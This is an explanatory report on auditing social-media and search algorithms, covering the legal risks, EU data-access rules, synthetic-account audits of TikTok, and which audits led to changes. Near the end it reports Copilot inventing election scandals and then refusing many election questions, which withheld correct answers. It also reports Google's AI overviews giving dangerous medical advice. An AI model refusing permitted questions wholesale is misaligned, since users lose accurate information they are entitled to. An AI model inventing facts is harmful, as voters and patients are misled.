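The main American computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the authorisation given. For years, auditors couldn't be sure whether breaking a website's terms was a crime. Christian Sandvig, who had set out the five audit designs, sued the US government over this in 2016 with several colleagues. Two of them, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, wanted to test job sites for discrimination by posting fictitious applicants and vacancies.

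In *Sandvig v. Barr*, decided in March 2020, a federal district court in Washington held that breaking a consumer website's terms of service isn't by itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The plaintiffs' planned research was therefore legal under that law, so the judge dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the US Constitution protects such research. The ruling doesn't bind other courts or stop a company from suing for breach of contract.

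The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA the following year in *Van Buren v. United States*. It held that a police officer who looked up a number plate for money hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because his job allowed him to use the database. But the court did not decide whether a written policy can make access unauthorised, or whether only a technical barrier such as a password can.

Contract law is now a larger risk than the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In 2022, an appeals court found that hiQ, a company that scraped public LinkedIn profiles, probably hadn't violated the CFAA. Later that year, a lower court ruled that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly because its contractors had used fake accounts, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment. In 2024, another court held that Meta's terms didn't forbid scraping public pages while logged out. Auditing search results without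 an account is therefore safer than auditing a feed that requires one.

Logged-out collection still carries some risk. In December 2025, Google sued SerpAPI, the service Grossman and colleagues used for their search audit, and accused it of bypassing technical protections in breach of copyright law. An auditor who depends on such a service could lose it halfway through a study.

### Three disputes over data collection

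Researchers at New York University ran the Ad Observatory, a public database of political adverts on Facebook. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the adverts they saw and Facebook's explanation for showing each one. Facebook told the researchers to stop in October 2020. In August 2021 it disabled their personal accounts and cut off their access to its research tools.

Facebook said the extension collected usernames and profile links from people who hadn't agreed to take part. It also cited its 2019 privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). That settlement followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a quiz app had harvested data about users' friends. The researchers replied that the people who hadn't agreed were advertisers, whose names were already public. Mozilla reviewed the extension's code and found that it didn't collect personal posts or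 information about friends. An FTC official then told Facebook that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, used a similar extension to study Instagram. About 1,500 volunteers let it record their feeds, and the group reported that Instagram favoured pictures of people showing bare skin. In May 2021, Facebook, which owns Instagram, said the project broke its terms and violated EU privacy law, because the feeds contained posts by people who hadn't consented. AlgorithmWatch said its server deleted those people's data on arrival. It ended the project that July because it feared a lawsuit it couldn't afford. Facebook denied threatening to sue and said it had wanted to help the group comply.

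The companies' privacy argument has some merit, since a volunteer can't consent on behalf of friends. But anyone can check what an extension collects by reading its code. EU privacy law applies to auditors too, so they must have a lawful basis for handling personal data and collect only what they need.

In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that had published reports on hate speech on the platform. X accused it of scraping posts and of using someone else's login to reach data held by Brandwatch, a company that analyses social media. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X mainly wanted to punish the group for its criticism, although X had presented the case as one about data security. Most of the damages X claimed were for losing advertisers who left after reading the reports, not for the data collection. X appealed the dismissal.

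The US government has since become a source of risk too. In December 2025, it announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor speech. One of them was CCDH's head, Imran Ahmed, who lives legally in the US. A judge temporarily blocked the government from detaining him.

### Asking for public data

Platforms used to offer researchers more data voluntarily. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that X withdrew its free research API in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, a year later. (An API is an interface through which a program can request data directly.)

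Article 40(12) of the DSA now gives researchers a right to data that is publicly accessible on very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million users in the EU. Researchers apply to the company itself. According to the European Commission (2025), they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure, and request only what they need to study systemic risks in the EU. ANCOM, the Romanian regulator, explains in *Researchers’ access to data* that researchers at non-profit organisations can apply as well as those at universities.

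Public data could show how many self-harm videos people post on TikTok and how many views each one gets, but not what the feed recommends to a particular user.

Companies and researchers disagree about which data counts as public, and application procedures vary widely between companies, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report on a conference talk by the researcher Katrin Weller. The European Commission has taken action against several companies. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act, including its failure to give researchers proper access to public data. X's terms had prohibited even eligible researchers from scraping public data. The Commission also accepted commitments on public data from the online marketplace AliExpress, according to its *Commission holds roundtable on data access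 for vetted researchers* (2026).

In October 2025, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had also made it too hard for researchers to get public data. Companies can respond to a preliminary finding before any final decision. Meta has since settled another part of its case with binding commitments on how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. The Commission's announcement of 30 November 2026, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA*, doesn't mention data for researchers.

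### When the official data is incomplete

Even when a platform grants access, an auditor has to test the data it supplies. *Forgetful by Design?* (Rieder, Padilla and Coromina, 2025) audited the search function of YouTube's API by sending the same eleven queries every week for six months. The number of videos its searches returned from a given period fell sharply within 20 to 60 days of publication, although the videos were still online. Identical queries also returned different sets of videos from week to week.

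Another audit, *On YouTube Search API Use in Research* (2025), repeated identical queries over 12 weeks and also got inconsistent results. The search function returns at most 500 results per query, and YouTube removed a function for finding related videos in 2023.

Suppose an auditor searches YouTube in September for videos about an election in May and finds 50, although the same search in May would have found 400. The auditor might wrongly conclude that few people had posted about the election, or that YouTube had deleted most of the videos. To avoid this, auditors can search every week from the start and save each video's ID. They can then look up any videos missing from later searches to check whether they are still online.

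### Vetted access to internal data

Article 40(4) covers data that isn't public, and researchers have been able to apply for it since late October 2025. Each EU country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator, which handles the applications:

1. The researcher chooses a platform, describes the data, and explains why studying a systemic risk in the EU requires it.
2. The researcher applies through an online portal, with proof of affiliation to a research organisation, independence from commercial interests, and a plan for protecting the data.
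3. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides whether to approve the application. For most platforms, that is Ireland. The researcher's own national coordinator can make an initial assessment.
4. After approval, the coordinator sends the platform a formal request with a deadline.
5. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator decides.
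6. The researcher studies the data under the agreed security conditions and publishes the results free of charge.

Researchers outside the EU can apply, but most journalists and campaigners can't. A study of several platforms needs a separate application for each, and the security requirements follow demanding international standards.

By 19 May 2026, coordinators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission. Brandstätter (2026) reported the next day, in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, that no researcher had obtained access. In mid-September, Bruns wrote that coordinators still hadn't approved any applications. Nobody can therefore say how useful the data will be or how often platforms will object to sharing it.

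Applicants also have to guess what data a company holds. The DSA requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but Bruns describes these as superficial so far. Researchers have asked for records of A/B tests, which could reveal experiments like the one in which TikTok withheld a safety feature. Guessing is harder still with search engines, because outsiders know less about how their operators store data. The DSA covers Google Search, Bing and ChatGPT, which the Commission recently designated as a search engine.

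The US has no equivalent right. According to *User-Based Algorithmic Auditing* (Hacohen, 2023), the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would have made platforms share data with researchers and explain their ranking systems.

### What regulators can demand

Regulators can look beyond what a company chooses to publish. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021), written for Britain's planned online safety law, recommended that they examine a company's policies, its internal processes and the outcomes for users. They would read documents, interview staff, and run tests using methods such as scraping and synthetic accounts. The report also suggested that a regulator could make a platform build an API for the regulator's use.

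Under the DSA, the Commission can demand information, interview people who consent, and inspect a company's premises. It can order a platform to give access to its databases and algorithms and explain how they work. It can also appoint outside experts to help. Fines for breaking the DSA can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

In January 2025, the Commission ordered X to hand over internal documents about its recommender and any recent changes to it. It also told X to preserve documents about future changes for the rest of the year.

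The European Commission told TikTok in November 2026 to change its For You feed over a "rabbit hole effect", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). But regulators can't examine every feature of every platform themselves, so they have to decide what to investigate, and outsiders can help them by documenting problems.

### The audits that platforms pay for

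Article 37 requires every very large platform and search engine to pay for an independent audit of its compliance each year. The auditor examines the company's records and systems and gives a positive, positive with comments, or negative opinion. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the company has to act on the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so. It also has to publish the audit report, though it can remove confidential information.

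*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared four audit reports from the first round, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. The auditors were the accounting firms EY, which audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG, which audited TikTok. Both firms used a standard derived from financial auditing, in which auditors inspect documents, question staff, and check that a control works at one moment. This method suits an accounting system that rarely changes, but not a recommender that keeps learning from its users.

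The auditors applied very different tests to the same rules:

| Rule | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can change how the feed selects items | Compared the output before and after changing the options | Checked that the option was there and easy to reach | Couldn't get enough evidence for the whole period |
| No profiled adverts to minors | Said YouTube identified minors with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users state | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, because of a Commission investigation |
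| No adverts targeted using sensitive data | Checked that advertisers couldn't select it | Relied on contracts that make advertisers responsible | Tested a filter for forbidden keywords |

None of the advertising checks could detect indirect targeting. An advertiser who can't select "pregnant" might reach much the same people by selecting an interest in prams.

All the auditors faced similar difficulties, but TikTok's auditors admitted that they lacked evidence, and TikTok got worse conclusions than the other platforms. This could reward auditors for being vague about their limits. However, Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential parts may contain the missing figures.

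Paid auditors do sometimes reject a company's position. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI Consulting found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, after the site again refused to introduce age checks for all visitors. But the platform both pays the auditor and supplies its information, and Hacohen warns that such an audit may give the platform an undeserved seal of approval.

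Solarova and colleagues propose adding behavioural tests with synthetic accounts to ordinary audits. To check the ban on profiled adverts to minors, an auditor would create accounts for fictional users aged 14 to 17 and 18 to 25, giving both groups the same interests. The auditor would run each account for up to an hour a day for 20 days and count the adverts that matched its interests. This would test what the platform does over time, and the auditor could use the same measure on every platform. Ordinary audits would still have to cover security, staffing and internal procedures, which synthetic accounts can't reveal.

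Their rule for judging the result has a serious flaw, however. They would conclude that a platform profiles minors if the minors' share of matching adverts isn't significantly lower than the adults'. With only ten adverts, the difference would almost never be significant, so they would nearly always conclude that the platform profiles minors. It would be better to compare minors with different interests. If a 16-year-old who watches beauty videos gets no more beauty adverts than one who watches gaming videos, her viewing probably isn't determining her adverts.

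### Testing adverts to minors on TikTok

Researchers from the same Slovak institute used that comparison to audit TikTok in December 2025 (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026, *The DSA's Blind Spot*). They created pairs of accounts with the same gender, interest and location (Germany), one registered as a 16- or 17-year-old and the other as a 20- or 21-year-old. TikTok's only information about their ages was the birth dates given at registration.

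Each account spent a day searching for videos on its topic, then used the For You feed for an hour a day for ten days. A language model classified each video by its description as matching the account's interest or not. The account watched matching videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them, and skipped the rest. The researchers dropped a fourth pair, interested in politics, because its videos were hard for both the software and the human checkers to label.

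The other six accounts saw 7,095 videos, and a second model classified 1,346 of them as adverts. It distinguished formal adverts, which a company pays TikTok to show, from commercial videos by creators and brands. The second group included paid partnerships and brands' promotions of their own products, with or without the label that TikTok's rules require. In a check of 113 videos, two people agreed with the model's classification about 90% of the time.

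| Account | Formal adverts that matched its interest | Creators' and brands' adverts that matched | Same topic among creators' and brands' adverts shown to other accounts in its age group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, 16 | 1 of 21 | 136 of 148 (92%) | 6% |
| Beauty, 21 | 2 of 6 | 154 of 240 (64%) | 4% |
| Fitness, 17 | None shown | 40 of 45 (89%) | 5% |
| Fitness, 20 | 58 of 301 | 214 of 233 (92%) | 25% |
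| Gaming, 16 | 3 of 7 | 41 of 44 (93%) | 0% |
| Gaming, 21 | 49 of 208 | 82 of 93 (88%) | 1% |

The researchers conclude that TikTok complies with the ban on profiled adverts to minors, but the evidence is thin because the three minors saw only 28 formal adverts between them. Three of the seven shown to the gaming minor matched its interest. This was statistically significant on the researchers' own test, though they rightly say the numbers are too small to rely on.

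The finding about creators' and brands' adverts is much stronger. Around nine in ten matched the minor's interest, and only 14 of the 237 carried TikTok's disclosure label. The DSA's ban doesn't cover any of them, because the DSA defines an advert as something the platform is paid to promote. TikTok can therefore fill a 16-year-old's feed with make-up promotions based on her viewing history without breaking the ban. The researchers want EU law to define adverts by their commercial purpose and to make platforms detect missing labels.

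They also report that profiling was five to eight times stronger for these adverts than for the formal adverts shown to adults. That comparison mixes two kinds of advert, and adults also saw adverts from creators and brands that closely matched their interests, so the audit doesn't show that TikTok singles out minors.

It also does not show that TikTok treats these adverts differently from other videos. The accounts liked and bookmarked everything on their topic, so the recommender may have shown them more videos on that topic, including commercial ones. An auditor could test this by checking whether non-commercial videos matched the interest just as often. Having only one account for each age and interest makes the differences between minors and adults uncertain, but the gap between topics is too large to be explained this way.

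The audit probably broke TikTok's terms of service. Solarova and colleagues argue that Article 40(12) permits this for research on systemic risks. The decision against X supports their argument for scraping, because it treated a ban on collecting public data as a breach of the DSA. But Article 40(12) doesn't mention fake accounts, and a company could argue that a personalised feed isn't publicly accessible data. Until a court or the Commission settles the question, auditors who rely on this argument should get legal advice before they create the accounts.

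## What audit results have changed

A platform that changes after an audit may have been planning the change anyway. Auditors like to claim credit and companies rarely give it, so a reader should ask four questions before accepting that an audit caused a change:

1. Did the audit come out before the company or authority began work on the change?
2. Did the company or authority cite the audit, or do something so specific to it that another cause is unlikely?
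3. Did a repeat test confirm that the system now behaves differently?
4. Was the difference still there months later?

The repeat test has to include every original probe, not just the ones that failed. Suppose a chatbot has a random 30% chance of getting each of 200 questions wrong. One run produces about 60 wrong answers. If the auditor repeats only those 60 questions, the chatbot will get about 42 right, even though nobody has fixed anything.

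The best model for such a test comes from face recognition. An audit published in early 2018 found that software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii often misclassified darker-skinned women as men. For *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated that audit on the same photographs in August 2018 and added software from Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | August 2018 |
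|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies named in the first audit had improved a great deal, and two of them now did far better than Amazon and Kairos, which it hadn't named. Amazon and Kairos may have improved too, but the first audit didn't test them, so there are no earlier results to compare.

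A search auditor could estimate an audit's effect by testing two engines before and after publication but naming only one in public. If errors fall from 20% to 8% on the named engine and from 18% to 14% on the other, the named engine improved by eight percentage points more, and the audit may account for that difference. The estimate will be too low if the second company reads the audit and fixes its own engine.

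### The case against TikTok's feed

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission published preliminary findings that TikTok's For You feed breaches the DSA (press release IP/26/2361). The Commission is concerned that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, which can do harm when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*).

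The Commission alleges that TikTok didn't properly assess this risk and that its safeguards don't work. Officials told journalists that TikTok's software for varying the feed was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "Not interested" button stopped working after a while (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

The button worked well in the audit by Kaplan and colleagues, which seems to conflict with the finding about it. But in some of their runs, the topic came back when the account started watching it again. That fits the Commission's complaint that TikTok prioritizes viewing time over a user's request to see less of something (The Brussels Times, *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks*, 2026).

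The investigators obtained TikTok's internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. One official told reporters that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". This is encouraging for outside auditors, though few could have obtained the internal documents.

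The Commission keeps its test methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them. As a result, the public doesn't know whether the investigators used synthetic accounts, and nobody outside the case can repeat their tests.

It is also unclear whether earlier audits influenced the case. In November 2023, Amnesty International published tests in which TikTok showed accounts posing as 13-year-olds many videos about depression and suicide. The Commission opened formal proceedings three months later and listed "rabbit hole effects" among its concerns. Amnesty's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) says the Commission echoed Amnesty's earlier findings, and asks it to include Amnesty's newer tests in the investigation.

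The timing fits, but the officials Martin quotes don't credit any outside audit. When the Commission issued separate findings on TikTok's addictive design in February 2026, Amnesty pointed to its own research but didn't claim that the Commission had used it (*European Commission must urgently enforce landmark law to stop TikTok’s addictive harms*). The investigation file may contain outside audits, but it isn't public.

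In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) examined TikTok's 2025 risk report. TikTok rated the risk from a group of problems, including repeated exposure to similar videos, as "Medium-High" before its safeguards and "Medium" after them. To support the lower rating, it cited its removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the safeguard against repetition applies to videos that TikTok allows, so the number of removals doesn't measure whether that safeguard works. A behavioural test that counts how many similar videos an account gets would measure this directly.

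TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews. The findings aren't final. TikTok can examine the file and reply in writing, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it decides whether TikTok broke the law. The Commission has said that TikTok needs to stop using viewing time to choose videos, rely more on what users say they want, make its controls easier to use, and test the algorithm regularly, but TikTok isn't yet legally required to make these changes.

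These were the Commission's fifth preliminary findings against the company. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie complains in *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) that there have been no far-reaching consequences so far. But the part of the case on advertising transparency ended with binding commitments in December 2025.

The Commission can act faster when the target is a single feature. In April 2024 it challenged a TikTok Lite scheme that rewarded people for using the app more. By August, TikTok had agreed to withdraw it from the EU permanently. Nobody had to estimate what a typical user saw, and TikTok could drop the scheme without rebuilding its feed.

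### A safeguard that followed a disputed test

TikTok introduced its safeguard against repetition after the *Wall Street Journal* audited it with automated accounts in the summer of 2021. TikTok disputed the audit, objecting that bots lack the varied interests of real people. That December, it announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending runs of similar videos about subjects such as extreme dieting, sadness and breakups, according to Tubefilter's *Senators question TikTok over algorithm experiment that denied users protection* (2026).

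The newspaper's test came before the announcement, but so did other pressures. US senators had questioned TikTok about the same problem at a hearing in October 2021. In a letter to the company published by the U.S. Senate (2026), two senators asked whether TikTok had begun work on the safeguard by the date of the hearing. If TikTok began that work before the newspaper published its test, the test can't have been the original cause.

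Outside tests don't settle whether the safeguard worked. The Finnish researchers who repeated the newspaper's experiment in December 2021 found no rabbit hole, but nobody knows whether their accounts had the safeguard. TikTok could test it much better, because it withheld the safeguard from about a tenth of its US users and could compare them with the rest. The senators asked for the complete results of TikTok's experiment by 1 September 2026.

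### An audit with no visible effect on the feed

Amnesty asked TikTok in March 2025 what it had changed since the 2023 audit. According to Amnesty, TikTok listed general well-being measures, most of which already existed in 2023, and gave no evidence of new measures aimed at rabbit holes. TikTok later added meditation exercises and "Well-being Missions", which encourage people to use its well-being tools, but neither addresses how the feed selects videos.

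That July and August, an Amnesty researcher ran three accounts in France, all registered as 13-year-olds. The researcher watched each video about sadness or mental health twice and skipped everything else. Within 20 minutes, almost every video in the three feeds was about mental health, and up to half were sad or depressive. All three accounts got videos expressing suicidal thoughts within three hours.

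Amnesty then worked with researchers to copy parts of one account's viewing history to ten new accounts, and ran two more as a baseline. In one pair of accounts, sad or depressive videos made up 4.9% of the history and almost 13% of the next recommendations. In another, the share rose from 7.6% to 16%. The effect was weaker for videos about self-harm, but accounts that had watched more of them were still recommended more.

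Amnesty treats a higher share of sad videos in the recommendations than in the viewing history as evidence that TikTok overemphasises them. That goes too far, because an account that watches every sad video and skips the rest has shown a strong preference, and any personalised feed would probably respond to it. The margins of error are also too narrow, because they were calculated as if 402 videos from each pair of accounts were independent. But TikTok claims to break up clusters of sad videos, and the three manual accounts are good evidence that it doesn't always do so, even for a user registered as 13.

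The tests show that the problem still existed, but not whether it got better or worse after 2023, because the first audit used accounts in Kenya, the Philippines and the United States. Amnesty's work may have influenced the Commission more than TikTok's product, but neither link has been proved.

### Health answers that Google withdrew

In early January 2026, the *Guardian* reported that Google's AI overviews were giving misleading medical advice. In one, the advice for people with pancreatic cancer was to avoid high-fat foods. TechSpot notes that experts recommend the opposite and that avoiding these foods may increase the risk of death. Other overviews gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for differences such as age and sex.

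On 11 January, the newspaper reported that Google had removed the overviews for two queries, one about normal results for liver blood tests and one about liver function tests. The overviews were still missing two days later, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare*.

Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026) reports that Google said it doesn't comment on individual removals and works on broad improvements. Google didn't credit the *Guardian*, but the newspaper had shown it the findings, and the company is unlikely to have picked those queries independently within days. Of these cases, this one provides the strongest evidence that an outside test changed a product.

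The change was also very small. Slightly reworded versions of the queries could still produce an overview, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. Eight months later, Agnoli and colleagues still got overviews for nearly all their health questions, so Google clearly hadn't withdrawn the feature from health searches in general. Because their questions were much longer than the *Guardian*'s, the result doesn't show whether the two removals lasted.

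The *Guardian* later tested how Google presents warnings that its medical answers might be wrong. In *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory reported that the company was playing these warnings down. Google couldn't fix this one query at a time, because making the warnings more prominent would mean changing the design of every medical overview.

### Copilot's election answers

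In autumn 2023, AlgorithmWatch and the research group AI Forensics asked Microsoft's chatbot, now called Copilot, about elections in Switzerland and two German states. About a third of its answers contained factual errors, including wrong election dates, outdated lists of candidates and invented scandals.

The groups told Microsoft about some of the errors, and the company promised to address them. A month later, the groups took another sample and found that little had improved.

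In May 2024, the Commission ordered Microsoft to hand over internal documents about the risks of generative AI in Bing, including Copilot. It said it suspected a breach of the DSA and mentioned invented answers that could mislead voters. The audit had already described the same risk, but the Commission's announcement didn't mention the audit. Several other groups and journalists had also reported chatbots' election errors by then, and the European Parliament election was three weeks away. The audit probably contributed to the order, but nobody can say how much.

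The request was a demand for evidence, not a finding that Microsoft had broken the law. By that summer Copilot was refusing to answer many election questions, which prevented errors but also withheld correct answers. AI Forensics found that Copilot refused much more often in some languages than in others, so a voter could still get an unreliable answer by asking in a different language.

### Which outcomes are common

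| Change | Type | Did an audit come first? | Cited or clearly matched? | Confirmed and lasting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google removes two health answers | Narrow fix | Yes | Matched the exact queries | Confirmed for two days; rewording could get round it |
| Copilot refuses election questions | Narrow fix | Yes | Same subject, but no known credit | Confirmed, but uneven across languages |
| TikTok tries to break up runs of similar videos | Design change | Before the announcement, but perhaps not before the work began | No known credit | Later tests still found such runs |
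| The Commission demands documents from Microsoft | Enforcement | Yes | Same risk, but audit not named | Not a product change |
| The Commission issues findings on TikTok's feed | Enforcement | Yes | No outside audit named | No product change yet |
| The EU proposes limits on feeds for children | New law | Yes | Officials cited their own TikTok investigation | Not yet law |

Narrow fixes are the easiest result to get. A company can block a query or hashtag within days, at almost no cost and without admitting that anything else is wrong. Design changes are rarer because they affect every user and may reduce the time people spend on the service. The one design change in the table is also the hardest result to attribute to an audit.

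Regulators often ask questions and open investigations, but seldom reach a final decision. The TikTok case took more than two and a half years to get from formal proceedings to preliminary findings on the feed.

New law is the rarest outcome, and the table contains only a proposal. The KIDS Act, which the Commission introduced in September 2026, would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement to choose what children see. Martin reports that officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. The link is much clearer than it is for most audits, but the Commission was citing its own work.

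In the US, a Senate committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act in August 2026. The senators' letter supporting the bill cites TikTok's internal documents, which journalists and lawsuits made public, but doesn't mention any test run from the user's side.

Six cases can't show how often each outcome occurs, especially because people write about audits that got a response. Most audits probably get none. Ojewale and colleagues found no registry of audit reports, so nobody can follow a complete set and count the results.

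### Whether to warn the company

Auditors have good reasons to show a company their findings before publication. The company may point out a mistake, and if the system is giving dangerous advice, users benefit from an early fix. The face-recognition auditors, the *Guardian* and Amnesty all shared their findings in advance, although TikTok didn't reply to Amnesty before publication.

A company contacted before publication may fix the auditor's examples and then tell reporters that the problem no longer exists. An auditor should therefore finish collecting data and save dated copies of every page before making contact. Setting a deadline also helps, so that the company can't delay publication by promising to look into the matter.

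A warning can also help show whether the audit caused a change. Suppose an auditor finds 60 AI overviews that describe a product wrongly and sends Google a random half of them. A month later, 24 of the 30 disclosed answers are right, as are nine of the 30 withheld. The nine reflect chance and general improvement, so the other 15 corrections among the disclosed answers are probably due to the warning. The gap also suggests that Google mostly corrected the examples it had seen. An auditor shouldn't do this with dangerous medical advice, because the errors withheld from Google could harm people.

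### Examples or rates

An example is easy to understand and hard to deny. Anyone could type the *Guardian*'s queries into Google and see, without statistics, that advice for cancer patients was wrong. But the company may fix only that example, and it can reply that the example isn't typical.

A rate shows the size of the problem and gives later auditors a baseline, but it is easier to dispute than individual examples because it depends on which queries or accounts the auditor chose. Companies often object that the sample was unrepresentative, and sometimes they are right. An auditor who wants a design change should publish a rate with a few examples and explain how common the examples are.

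Examples can also do harm, so an audit of self-harm videos shouldn't give readers links, creators' names, descriptions of methods or the coded words people use to avoid moderation. The auditor can give these to the platform and the regulator privately and publish only the categories and totals.

### The regulator or the press

Press coverage got two health answers removed within days, but Google could decide how much to change. A regulator can demand internal documents and order a company to redesign its product, but this may take years and requires a law that covers the problem. The videos in the TikTok case were legal, so the Commission could act only because the DSA makes large platforms reduce risks from their own design.

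Journalists need a clear finding and people willing to talk about it, while regulators need the raw records, the method, and an explanation of which legal duty the company may have broken. Amnesty tried to serve both by including interviews with families and a chapter on the DSA alongside its tests.

An auditor may want to go to the regulator before publishing if the regulator is likely to run its own tests, because publicity gives the company time to correct the examples before an investigator sees them. But the regulator may do nothing, or may keep its investigation confidential for years while people continue to use the product. The auditor can agree on a short head start with the regulator and publish when it ends, whether or not the regulator has acted.
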